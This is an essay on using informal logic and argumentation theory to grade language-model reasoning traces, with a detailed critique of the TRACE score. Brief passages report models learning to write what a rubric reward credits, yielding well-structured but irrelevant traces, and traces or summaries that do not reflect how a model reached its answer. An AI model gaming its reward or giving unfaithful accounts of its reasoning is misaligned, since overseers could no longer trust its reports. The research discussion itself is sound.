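# What informal logic and argumentation theory offer for grading machine reasoning

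## Standards for good arguments, and what a model gives us to grade

Informal logic is the part of philosophy that studies how to tell good arguments from bad ones in ordinary language, such as those in newspapers, courtrooms and student essays. An argument here is one or more premises offered as reasons for a conclusion. Argumentation theory is a wider field that also includes rhetoric, linguistics and the study of debate. Both fields took shape in the second half of the twentieth century, largely in university classrooms, and they dealt with arguments made by people.

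Current large language models usually write out their reasoning before answering a hard question, sometimes at great length. If the question has an answer key, a grader can ignore the reasoning and check the answer. But people also ask models whether a policy is fair, whether a patient needs a scan, or how likely a war is, and then the grader has little to judge except the reasoning. Philosophers have several standards for judging such reasoning, but they devised them for other purposes, and some fit a machine's reasoning better than others.

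### Why validity was too narrow

Logic students in the 1950s learned one main standard, deductive validity. An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. If the premises are also true, the argument is sound. Validity depends only on form, and students can test simple forms mechanically with a truth table.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle called for an "informal logic" in 1954. In 1958 another British philosopher, Stephen Toulmin, published *The Uses of Argument*, which attacked the idea that every significant argument fits into formal terms. North American teachers took up this criticism in the following decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* connects this to the protests against the Vietnam War, when students pressed for courses relevant to the issues of the day.

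In *What Is Informal Logic?*, Blair (2014) describes first-hand what happened when such teachers turned to letters to the editor and opinion columns. Students had to learn a lot of symbolic logic before they could interpret a newspaper argument. Putting the text into logical form usually meant simplifying its sentences, which changed their meaning. Many arguments that seemed cogent then came out invalid. Adding a premise the writer had left unstated could make them valid, but often the only premise that would do so was plainly false.

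"The forecast gives heavy rain this afternoon, so you should take an umbrella to work" is good advice but an invalid argument, because the forecast could give heavy rain even if you had no use for an umbrella. Adding the premise that everyone should take an umbrella to work whenever the forecast gives heavy rain makes the argument valid, but that premise is false, since someone who drives from one garage to another doesn't need an umbrella.

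Validity is also too coarse a standard for grading. Hansen points out in *Are There Methods of Informal Logic?* that formal logic yields only "valid" or "invalid", when often the right verdict is "pretty good, but could be better". Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023) add in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* that the standard rejects strong inductive arguments and accepts useless ones such as "Pierre and Marie Curie were both physicists, therefore Marie Curie was a physicist".

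Some informal logicians still defend validity as a standard. Leo Groarke's "natural language deductivism" treats every everyday argument as valid by adding the unstated premise "if these reasons hold, then so does the conclusion". Any doubt about the inference then becomes doubt about the added premise. This approach is coherent and makes assumptions explicit, but because every argument passes, validity no longer separates good arguments from bad ones. The grader still has the hard task of deciding how far to believe the added premise, and formal logic doesn't help with that.

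### Taking an argument to pieces

Toulmin modelled argument on the law court, where someone makes a claim and has to defend it under questioning. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the six parts that Toulmin found in such a defence, using Toulmin's example of whether Harry is a British subject. The table shows this example alongside the umbrella example.

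| Part | Question behind it | Harry | The umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What are you asserting? | Harry is a British subject | You should take an umbrella to work |
| Data | What have you got to go on? | Harry was born in Bermuda | The forecast gives heavy rain this afternoon |
| Warrant | How do you get from the data to the claim? | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | When the forecast gives heavy rain, a commuter should generally carry an umbrella |
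| Backing | Why does the warrant hold? | The nationality statutes | Same-day forecasts are usually right, and an umbrella is little trouble to carry |
| Qualifier | How strong is the step? | Presumably | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | What exceptions would defeat it? | His parents were aliens, or he has become an American | You drive door to door, or the wind is too strong for umbrellas |

Formal logic tends to obscure the warrant, a general licence to move from facts of one kind to claims of another. A warrant can have exceptions and still be useful, and what counts as good backing for it depends on the field. Toulmin compared three similar-looking warrants, which let us presume that a whale is a mammal, that someone from Bermuda is British and that someone from Saudi Arabia is Muslim. A biologist backs the first with a system of classification, a lawyer backs the second with statutes, and the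 third requires statistics on religious belief. If Toulmin is right, no single test of backing works across subjects, so someone who grades reasoning in law and zoology needs to know what lawyers and zoologists accept. Formal logicians prefer examples from mathematics, which Toulmin thought extremely unrepresentative.

### Acceptable, relevant, sufficient

An argument can have all six of Toulmin's parts and still be bad because its data are false or its backing is weak. In their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), Blair and Ralph Johnson proposed three tests of quality. The premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the corresponding faults as problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion. *Logically Defending For Publication* (2010) lists six other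 textbooks that adopted the three tests with some changes of wording.

The best-known of these is by the Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier. She holds that an argument is cogent if and only if its premises are acceptable, are relevant to the conclusion, and provide good grounds for it. *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* (Allen, 2013) quotes her account at length. A premise is acceptable if it would be reasonable for the person addressed to accept it, for example because it is common knowledge or is supported by reliable testimony, a proper appeal to authority, or another cogent argument. A premise is relevant if its truth would count in favour of the conclusion. The grounds are good if they make it rational to accept the conclusion, which requires more than some support.

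Govier's conditions can be applied to the umbrella argument. Its premise rests on authority, so the reader checks whether the forecaster is credible, whether the forecast falls within a genuine field of expertise, and whether other experts agree. A forecast of an afternoon's weather normally passes these checks, which makes the premise acceptable. The premise is also plainly relevant, as "your aunt gave you that umbrella" would not be. One forecast is good enough grounds for carrying an umbrella, but it might not be for calling off an outdoor wedding, even though the forecast and its reliability would be the same. How much support is enough depends on what is at stake in accepting the conclusion, and the argument itself doesn't show this.

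This standard requires premises to be acceptable, but not necessarily true. Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* (1970) turned many informal logicians against the older view, argued that truth is neither sufficient nor necessary. A true premise that nobody has reason to believe persuades no reasonable person, and a reasonably probable premise will often do. Allen is not convinced, and thinks a theory can hold both that a good argument must have true premises and that an argument is good *for an audience* only if that audience has good reason to accept them as true. A grader without an answer key can judge a premise only by the reasons available for believing it, so the difference matters less in grading than it seems. It matters a great deal if the premise later turns out false and someone asks whether the reasoning was at fault.

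Hansen raises a more practical objection. Informal logicians require the premises of an argument in economics to be acceptable, but without an economist they can check only whether the premises are vague or inconsistent. So Hansen would confine informal logic to the step from premises to conclusion. This would make the discipline tidier, but a grader cannot ignore the premises, because a fluent inference from a false premise about drug dosages is useless. A general-purpose grader, human or machine, can therefore judge relevance and sufficiency more reliably than acceptability, though judging sufficiency still takes some knowledge of what evidence is missing.

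Critics have also called relevance redundant, since premises cannot be sufficient unless they are relevant. Blair concedes this but keeps the test because people do put irrelevant premises into their arguments, and a reader has to set these aside before weighing the rest. *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, which he wrote thirty years later, still keeps all three criteria, though in "much-modified roles".

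### Arguing by rules

In Amsterdam, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that starts from a disagreement between two people. It describes an ideal "critical discussion" between a protagonist, who defends a standpoint, and an antagonist, who doubts it. The discussion has four stages: the parties identify their difference of opinion, establish what they already agree on, argue, and decide whether the defence has succeeded. It ends well if the protagonist gives up the standpoint or the antagonist gives up the doubt. In *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, van Eemeren and Garssen list ten rules for such a discussion and treat every fallacy as a breach of one of them.

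| Rule | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Preventing the other side from advancing a standpoint or from questioning one |
| 2. Burden of proof | Refusing to defend your own standpoint on request |
| 3. Standpoint | Attacking a standpoint that the other side never put forward |
| 4. Relevance | Defending a standpoint with irrelevant argument, or with no argument at all |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Foisting hidden premises on the other side, or disowning your own |
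| 6. Starting point | Passing off a disputed point as agreed, or denying an agreed one |
| 7. Validity | Presenting reasoning as formally conclusive when it is logically invalid |
| 8. Argument scheme | Claiming a conclusive defence on the strength of an unsuitable or misapplied pattern of argument, such as an appeal to the wrong expert |
| 9. Concluding | Keeping a standpoint after its defence has failed, or keeping the doubt after the defence has succeeded |
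| 10. Usage | Using unclear or ambiguous wording, or deliberately misreading the other side's |

Several of these rules apply as easily to a single piece of writing as to a debate. For example, a reader can spot a straw man (rule 3) or an assumption treated as already agreed (rule 6). The rules on freedom and burden of proof require a live opponent, so they apply when a user challenges a model's answer but not while the model is writing out its reasoning alone.

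In their rules, Van Eemeren and Grootendorst judge what arguers publicly commit themselves to and disregard private states of mind, a principle that will matter a good deal for machines. Their students learn to ignore a speaker's grudge from a divorce, for example. This is a sensible rule for settling a dispute between two people.

Together, these theories reflect three old views of what makes an argument good. On the logical view, an argument is good to the extent that its reasons justify its conclusion. On the rhetorical view, a good argument persuades its audience. On the dialectical view, an argument's quality depends on how the arguer conducts an exchange with people who disagree, including how well the arguer answers their objections. Johnson's view is partly dialectical, since he holds that premises and a conclusion are only the core of an argument, which is incomplete until it addresses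 objections and rival positions.

Logical, dialectical and rhetorical verdicts on the same argument can differ. A photograph of last week's ruined suit may persuade a colleague to carry an umbrella when the forecast did not, which makes it a better argument rhetorically but a worse one logically. If she has just explained that she drives to work, repeating the forecast fails dialectically, even if the forecast is accurate. Rhetorical quality is also the hardest of the three to measure consistently because, as Hoffmann and Catrambone note, following the philosopher Richard Feldman, whether an argument convinces people depends partly on how stubborn or gullible they are. When users vote for the model answer they prefer out of two, their votes at least partly measure rhetorical success, even if the survey's designers meant to measure something else.

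### Four texts and three questions

A model can give a grader up to four kinds of text. The *answer* is the result. The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is what the model writes before the answer. The *justification* is the explanation it gives the user with the answer or after it. Some products withhold the trace and show only a *summary* of it. A summary can leave out steps that are in the trace or hide flaws in its reasoning, so grading the summary is not the same as grading the trace.

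Graders also run together three questions about these texts. Is the answer correct? Do the written steps support it? Do the written steps reflect how the model actually got there? Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, keep the three apart. They call a trace *valid* when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They call it *faithful* when it reflects the information that the model relied on to reach its answer. ("Valid" here is looser than the logicians' word. A trace about a moral question can support its answer well without making it certain.)

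A jacket costs £80, and a buyer gets 25 per cent off and then uses a £5 voucher, so the correct answer is £55. One trace subtracts £20, then £5, and reaches £55. Another miscalculates the discount as £15, which leaves £65, then subtracts £10 for the voucher instead of £5 and also reaches £55. Its answer is correct, but the trace is invalid. A third starts from a price of £100 instead of £80, makes no further mistakes and reaches £70. A grader who checks only whether each line follows from the one before will pass this third trace, but one who applies Nwadike and colleagues' definition will fail it at the first line.

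None of this tests faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing it by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a tester changes "60" to "70" in the flawless trace and lets the model continue. If the model depends on what it has written, it should now answer 65. If it still answers 55, it may have gotten the result some other way, without relying on the trace. It may also have corrected the planted error, so the tester has to read the rest of the trace before drawing conclusions. A valid trace with a correct answer can fail this test, and a trace can be faithful even if every step is wrong.

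Some researchers conclude from such failures that traces are poor evidence of anything. Nwadike and colleagues reply that faithfulness is something to measure and improve, and that outsiders often have nothing better than traces, because many developers do not release the internal workings of their leading models. That seems right, but it leaves argumentation theory with a smaller role than one might hope. Toulmin's parts, Govier's conditions and the Amsterdam rules all apply to the written text, so a grader can use them to judge whether a trace or a justification supports its answer, but not whether it is faithful. Pragma-dialectics sets faithfulness aside on principle, though someone overseeing a model may care about it.

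### Convincing someone and finding out

Another mismatch is that most of these standards suit a person defending a view they already hold. In Toulmin's scheme, the person makes a claim first and gives data when somebody challenges it. In a critical discussion, the protagonist has a standpoint before the argument begins. In a model's trace, the claim often comes last, after the model has dropped several candidates.

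Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished seven types of dialogue, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tabulates. In *persuasion*, the parties hold conflicting opinions and each tries to win the other over. In *inquiry*, they lack proof and try to establish what is true. In *discovery*, they look for a hypothesis that explains something, and in *deliberation*, they have to decide what to do. The other types are negotiation, information-seeking and quarrelling. Each type has its own norms. For example, a barrister can properly mention only the evidence for her client, but a detective who did the same would be doing the job badly.

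Reasoning to find out looks more like a search. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a process in which the reasoner starts from the problem *x*, passes through states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on, chooses each step in light of the previous state, and stops at the first state that meets a stopping condition. The number of steps depends on the problem, and dead ends are normal. For example, a reasoner might write that the culprit is the gardener, reject that a page later, and settle on the butler. If this trace is read as one long argument, its premises contradict one another, which Govier counts as unacceptable, and the page about the gardener is irrelevant to the final conclusion. A grader who applied her conditions line by line would mark the trace down for considering a possibility and dropping it for good reason, and would prefer a trace that went straight to the butler.

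It is sensible to apply the conditions for a cogent argument to the justification, or to the line of reasoning in the trace that survives to the end, and to judge the search by other criteria. These include whether it covered the serious alternatives, whether it included looking for evidence against the leading candidate, and whether it stopped too soon. Johnson's demand that an arguer deal with objections carries over best to the search, since an inquirer needs objections at least as much as an advocate does. But an advocate can choose objections he can answer, so a grader who sees only the finished justification will have trouble telling an inquirer from an advocate.

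### Rubrics, judges and agreement

To grade by any of these standards, a grader needs a *rubric*, a written set of criteria that describes each level of performance. "Sufficiency, 0 to 3" is a start, but "3: the premises address every part of the conclusion" is better. Hoffmann and Catrambone give a good example of a criterion that requires little subjective judgment. The economist Nicholas Stern concluded in 2006 that the benefits of early action on climate change far outweigh the costs of not acting. The premises must therefore cover both acting and not acting, and anyone who understands the conclusion can see whether one side is missing. A rubric can settle whether premises are missing, but not whether Stern was right to discount future costs and benefits at 1.4 per cent a year, because competent economists disagree about that.

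People are slow and expensive graders, so developers and researchers often give the rubric to an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the reasoning and returns a score. Nwadike and colleagues prefer a mechanical check where one exists, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof through a checker, and they count rubric scores as weaker evidence. Questions of fairness or foreign policy usually have no such check, so the wording of the rubric matters much more.

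Scores can also be used to train the model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the reward comes from a rubric, the model learns to write whatever the rubric gives credit for, whether or not that is good reasoning.

Before trusting any of these scores, one would like to know whether a second grader would have given the same ones. This is *inter-rater agreement*, and the raw percentage flatters the graders, because some matches happen by luck. Suppose two graders each pass 80 traces out of 100. They pass 70 of the same traces and fail 10 of the same ones, so they agree on 80 per cent. But two graders who passed 80 per cent at random, without reading a word, would both pass 64 traces on average (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4 (0.2 × 0.2),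 and so would agree on 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for two graders, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was available:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.375 is much less impressive than 80 per cent. If each grader had passed only half the traces, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

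Graders can agree reasonably well on the quality of arguments. Hoffmann and Catrambone report that two coders reached "good" to "very good" reliability on their criteria. But those coders had substantial training, worked in controlled conditions, and used criteria chosen because educated people should not disagree about them. Agreement also doesn't prove that the marks are right, since two graders who both give extra credit for length can agree closely.

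## Scoring reasoning traces by Toulmin's parts of an argument

A grader could use Toulmin's six parts of an argument to assess a reasoning trace without an answer key, by labeling each sentence with the part it plays and checking whether the parts fit together. Kim and Yang (2026) automated this in *TRACE*, and they offer the resulting score, also called TRACE, for open-ended questions.

### How the score works

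A program splits the trace into sentences. A small language model, the classifier, then gives each sentence one or more of eight labels, or none. Six labels are Toulmin's: claim, data, warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal. Kim and Yang took the other two from the psychologist John Flavell's work on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In a *monitoring* sentence, the reasoning model checks itself or notices a mistake ("Wait, I need to be more careful"). In an *evaluation* sentence, it judges its own reasoning ("which is correct").

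The larger part of the score, *state validity*, measures whether each sentence is a well-formed piece of argument by itself. Kim and Yang allow five labels to stand alone (claim, data, warrant, backing, evaluation) and five pairs (claim with data, claim with evaluation, data with warrant, warrant with backing, backing with evaluation). A sentence whose labels match one of these ten sets exactly scores 1. Any other sentence gets partial credit for its closest match, by a measure called Jaccard similarity: the number of labels the two sets share, divided by the number of different labels in the two together. If *l*ᵢ is the set of labels on sentence *i*, *s* is an allowed set and *N* is the number of sentences, then

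V = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₛ J(*l*ᵢ, *s*)

A sentence labelled as both claim and qualifier shares one of its two labels with the allowed set "claim", so it scores 0.5. No allowed set includes qualifier, rebuttal or monitoring, so a sentence with only those labels scores 0. A sentence with no label also scores 0.

*Transition coherence* measures the order of the sentences. The program skips unlabelled sentences, then pairs every label on one sentence with every label on the next. Some pairs count as good, such as warrant → claim, claim → backing, backing → claim and monitoring → data. Others count as bad: monitoring or qualifier followed by either of the two, rebuttal followed by rebuttal, and qualifier and rebuttal in either order. The rest are neutral. (In their worked cases Kim and Yang also count data → claim and data → warrant as good, though the list in their appendix leaves both out.)

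C = ½ × ((good − bad) / total + 1)

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

An unhedged trace of the umbrella argument might read, "The forecast gives heavy rain this afternoon. Heavy rain soaks a commuter who has no umbrella. So you should take an umbrella to work." Its sentences are labelled data, warrant and claim, in that order. Under these rules, V, C and the total are all 1, because every sentence is an allowed state and both transitions are good.

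Adding Toulmin's "presumably" to the conclusion makes it a claim with a qualifier. V falls to (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. There are now three label pairs, two good and one neutral, so C is also 0.83. Adding Toulmin's exception, "This does not hold if you drive door to door", introduces a rebuttal, and V becomes 2.5/4. The new sentence adds a neutral pair (claim → rebuttal) and a bad one (qualifier → rebuttal), so C is ½ × (1/5 + 1), or 0.6. The last row of the table omits the qualifier and rebuttal and instead adds a self-check after the opening sentence: "Let me check the date on that forecast. It is today's."

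| Trace | Labels | V | C | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | data; warrant; claim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With "presumably" | data; warrant; claim + qualifier | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| With "presumably" and the exception | data; warrant; claim + qualifier; rebuttal | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Confident, with a self-check | data; monitoring; data; warrant; claim | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The self-check was sensible and it succeeded. Kim and Yang's rules even credit the step from monitoring to data as "productive self-correction". But the checking sentence scores 0 for state validity, which has most of the weight in the score, so checking the premise lowers the trace's score by 0.18.

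### Would Toulmin mark down a qualifier?

The trace closest to Toulmin's own layout has the lowest score in the table. According to *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016), Toulmin defined the qualifier as the degree of force that the grounds confer on the claim in virtue of the warrant. By this definition, a qualifier is wrong if it is stronger or weaker than the evidence supports.

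Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, turn the scheme into a formal system and propose it as a standard for arguments written by language models. In it, every claim carries a qualifier, from "necessarily" down to "maybe", and every argument that is less than certain names an exception that would defeat it. The confident umbrella trace is incomplete by that standard. Even a proof has a qualifier. *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* lays out a geometrical proof in Toulmin's form, and its conclusion holds "with strict geometrical necessity". *GroundWork* (2026), which also tries to apply Toulmin to language models, uses qualifiers and rebuttals to let a reader narrow or challenge a claim without rejecting the whole argument.

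Kim and Yang can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a trace is partly a search. "Maybe it's B" halfway through may show only that the model hasn't decided yet, which isn't a qualifier in Toulmin's sense. Kim and Yang think that a lot of hesitation usually indicates uncertain reasoning and seldom useful self-regulation. They may be right, but that is an empirical claim about language models, and Toulmin's theory doesn't support it. Their classifier also puts both kinds of hedge under one label.

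The qualifier label also covers expressions of certainty. The example sentence on the public page for the classifier, KISTI's *TRACE-DeBERTa-v3-base*, is "Therefore, I conclude that the hypothesis is correct." The classifier gives it 0.95 for claim and 0.82 for qualifier, and it assigns any label that scores at least 0.5. So a model can lose marks for expressing either certainty or uncertainty.

A score closer to Toulmin's idea would compare the strength of each qualifier with the strength of the evidence. That is much harder to automate, because the grader has to know how good the evidence is. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) comes closer to this by training models to hedge in line with their own uncertainty, rather than to hedge less.

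### What the classifier can recognise

Kim and Yang trained the classifier on about 100,000 sentences that larger language models had labelled. To check it, three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand. Their agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.672. The classifier's agreement with them, measured by F1, was 0.666 on average over the eight labels. (F1 combines two quantities: how many of the sentences given a label deserve it, and how many of the sentences that deserve it get it. A perfect score is 1.)

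Kim and Yang conclude that the classifier is close to the human ceiling, but the two figures aren't comparable because only kappa corrects for chance. The scores for single labels are more informative. The classifier does best on qualifiers, which lower a trace's score. Its F1 for them is 0.821, because hedging words are easy to spot. It does worst on warrants, the part of an argument that Toulmin thought formal logic obscured. Its F1 there is 0.547, and it misses nearly half of the warrants.

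A deeper problem is that the classifier labels each sentence in isolation, while Toulmin's parts are roles that statements play in relation to each other. A fact is data for some claim, and a warrant connects that data to that claim. Take the trace "The forecast gives heavy rain this afternoon. People born in Bermuda are British subjects. So the butler did it." Its sentences are labeled data, warrant and claim, and with those labels it scores a perfect 1. A trace that keeps alternating between one claim and one piece of backing would also score 1. The butler argument would fail Govier's test of relevance, but nothing in the TRACE formula corresponds to that test.

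### Does a higher score mean better reasoning?

Kim and Yang's main evidence is a correlation between TRACE scores and accuracy. They ran seven models from 2025 on 39 benchmarks and scored 26,320 traces. Across the 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average TRACE score had a correlation of 0.741 with the share of correct answers, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 none. Trace length had a much weaker correlation with accuracy, at −0.147. In the lay summary of *TRACE* on the conference site, they write that AI systems "that reasoned more logically gave more accurate answers".

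The figure is somewhat inflated, because Kim and Yang tried many sets of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy. The main problem, though, is that some benchmarks are harder than others. A hard question can make a model both hesitate and answer wrongly, so hesitation and error would go together even if hesitating did no harm, or if it helped.

Kim and Yang also report the correlation within each model, where it ranges from 0.78 to 0.91, so the explanation cannot be merely that better models have a tidier style. These within-model correlations don't control for difficulty, which still varies from benchmark to benchmark. Comparing models on the same benchmark reduces this problem. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32 per cent, but their TRACE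 scores were nearly identical, at 0.581 and 0.582.

That pair is an extreme case, so looking at all seven models is fairer. The correlations below are calculated from the averages that Kim and Yang publish for each group of benchmarks.

| Benchmark group | Correlation across the seven models |
|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.92 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 0.53 |
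| AIME (contest mathematics) | 0.32 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many subjects) | 0.29 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | −0.05 |
| ARC (school science) | −0.16 |

There are only seven data points, and every model got at least 95 per cent right on GSM8K, which leaves little variation to predict. Still, the relation is mostly weaker than the within-model figures, which suggests that difficulty accounts for a good part of the headline number. The GPQA result shows that difficulty doesn't account for all of it.

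A better test is to have one model answer the same question many times and check whether its more hesitant attempts are the wrong ones. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, using ten models and 16 traces per question in mathematics and science. They measured the share of each trace spent on review (checking, restating or going back over earlier steps). In most models, traces with less review were more often correct, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse on mathematics. The share of steps in approaches that the model later abandoned predicted errors better, and did so in all ten models. When the researchers cut the abandoned branches out of wrong traces, accuracy rose substantially, which suggests that a failed attempt continues to mislead the model after it changes approach. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise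 found that changing approach mid-trace does not reliably raise accuracy.

So a penalty on hesitation has some basis, at least for the models in these experiments. But TRACE penalises doubting and checking alike, and there is evidence for treating them differently. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) divides the number of hedging expressions in a trace by the number of checking expressions plus one. Four hedges give a score of 4 with no checks and 1 with three checks, so checking lowers the uncertainty score. In tests on seven models, the quarter of traces with no hedges were correct 96 per cent of the time, though they may well have come from the easier questions.

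Hedges in the final answer are much less informative than this. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones.

### Fluent errors and hesitant successes

Kim and Yang acknowledge that TRACE measures form and does not check facts. They define a false positive as a wrong answer with a high score, which can come from a false premise, a misread question, an arithmetic error, outdated knowledge, or picking the wrong option after sound reasoning. A false negative is a correct answer with a low score. They suggest that it can come from a lucky guess, recall from memory, or reasoning that raises doubts but returns to its starting point.

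The paper's example of a false positive comes from a two-part chemistry question about whether oxygen is a weaker or stronger oxidant in basic solutions, and whether it reacts faster or slower in acidic ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the first part right from the standard reduction potentials. For the second, it assumed that more protons speed the reaction up and answered "faster", but the answer key has "slower". The model stopped to double-check only the first part. The trace still scored 0.86.

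In the false negative, GPT-OSS-20B had to diagnose a 22-year-old man who had become withdrawn over six weeks and reported messages from aliens through his television. It correctly answered schizophreniform disorder but scored 0.42. Kim and Yang attribute the answer to recall rather than systematic deduction, and suggest that a low score can indicate brittle reasoning. But the trace gives the criterion for the disorder (one to six months of symptoms) and rules out two alternatives: brief reactive psychosis, because the case mentions no acute stressor, and schizophrenia, because it requires more than six months of symptoms.

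This is how one reasons by elimination, and Kim and Yang's own table lists both sentences as valid. Yet both score 0 for state validity because the classifier labelled them as rebuttals. The trace is untidy, but it addresses the alternatives, as Johnson asks arguers to do, so the score is low because of the reasoning's form, even though the reasoning is good.

### Using the score as a judge and as a reward

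Kim and Yang then tried TRACE on open-ended tasks. They had GPT-4.1 pick the better response in pairs of responses by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and tested whether it had picked the one with the higher TRACE score. It had in 64 per cent of the mathematics tasks, 56 per cent of the coding tasks and 50 per cent of the creative writing tasks, the last being the same as chance. In mathematics, length alone would have predicted GPT-4.1's choice almost as well. It picked the response with the longer reasoning only 37 per cent of the time, so predicting that it would pick the shorter one would have been right about 63 per cent of the time.

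The training experiment produced a larger effect. Kim and Yang trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the GSM8K word problems. They used reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each problem and this reward:

reward = 2 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + TRACE + length term

The length term grows with the number of sentences but stays below 1, and TRACE is at most 1. A correct answer therefore always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however badly the model argued for it. In a comparison run, the reward omitted TRACE but kept the other terms.

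| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Correctness and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Correctness, length and TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

Adding TRACE gained nearly 7 points on problems like those in training and 2 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Since both runs had the same length reward, Kim and Yang attribute the gain to the structure of the argument. They report one figure per setting, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs. They also had no run that simply penalised hedging words. Such a run might have done as well, since the classifier is much better at spotting qualifiers than warrants, and in that case little of the gain would be due to Toulmin's scheme.

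In an appendix, Kim and Yang describe what happened when they removed parts of the reward. With TRACE as the only reward, the traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. With TRACE and the length term, the model wrote longer traces that were well structured but factually irrelevant, like the argument about the butler. Only the reward for correct answers kept the reasoning relevant to the problem, and that reward needs an answer key, which doesn't exist for the open-ended questions TRACE is meant for.

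## Questioning a model's moral arguments

A grader without an answer key could also search a trace for fallacies, which are, roughly, arguments that seem better than they are. Irving Copi's textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1961) explains eighteen informal fallacies, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, many people regarded his selection as the core of the subject. It includes appeals to authority, to popular opinion and to pity, and attacks on the arguer's character. Such a list is appealing as a rubric because these fallacies are easy to spot.

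### Why lists of fallacies make poor graders

Many of these patterns are often reasonable. A patient who takes a tablet because a doctor recommended it is relying on authority. "Don't build there, because the river floods" is a good appeal to consequences. "The river can't flood there, because then our houses would be worthless" is a bad one, since the price of a house is no evidence about a river. As the encyclopedia notes for appeals to pity, such arguments belong in decisions about what to do, and they go wrong more often as evidence about what is true. Moral questions are largely about what to do, so a grader who penalised every appeal to pity or consequences would mark down a lot of ordinary moral reasoning.

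Hamblin complained in 1970 that the typical textbook chapter on fallacies was "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined". The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro added that the textbooks contained very few examples of fallacies that anyone had actually committed. Hitchcock's *Textbook treatments of fallacies* (2023) examined six introductory textbooks that had each gone through at least ten editions, and found that their treatment of fallacies had not improved much.

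A list of fallacies is also always incomplete, because people can go wrong in more ways than anyone can name. An argument that commits none of the listed fallacies may still be bad.

### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Douglas Walton proposed that we stop treating these patterns as errors. An *argumentation scheme* is a common pattern of everyday reasoning that supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. Each scheme comes with *critical questions* about the ways that pattern tends to fail. A grader using this approach checks whether an appeal to authority stands up to its critical questions, rather than just whether the arguer made one.

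Walton's *On a Razor's Edge* (2014) sets out the scheme for argument from expert opinion. Its premises are that source E is an expert in a subject that contains proposition A and that E asserts A, and its conclusion is that A is true. Suppose a doctor says that an 81-year-old man with early dementia can still drive safely, and the man's daughter concludes that he can. The table applies Walton's six questions to her argument.

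| Question | General form | The doctor and the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? | How much experience does the doctor have with dementia? |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Does a family doctor know about fitness to drive? |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | Did the doctor say he can drive safely, or only that his memory loss is mild? |
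| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? | Does the doctor have a reason to go easy on him? |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Would a driving assessor say the same? |
| Backup evidence | Does E's assertion rest on evidence? | Did the doctor test his reactions? |

If the daughter cannot answer one of these questions adequately, her argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. A doctor who never tested the man's reactions may still be right about his driving. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of objection an *undercutter*, because it removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A *rebutter* gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a failed driving test. If she answers a question well, the argument stands until somebody asks another, and it gets stronger with each good answer.

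Walton noticed that some questions defeat an argument just by being asked, while others have no force until the questioner backs them up with evidence. Anyone may ask what the doctor actually said, but it would be unfair if just asking "Is the doctor honest?" defeated the argument. He and Thomas Gordon therefore sorted each scheme's questions into those the arguer must answer and those the questioner must support.

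Moti Mizrahi argues that an expert's word gives a claim weak support or none, citing evidence that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton accepts that experts are often wrong, but takes this as a reason to question them rather than disregard them. Mizrahi's argument also concerns only the bare form "E says A, therefore A", without the other premises and questions that distinguish a driving assessor from a celebrity.

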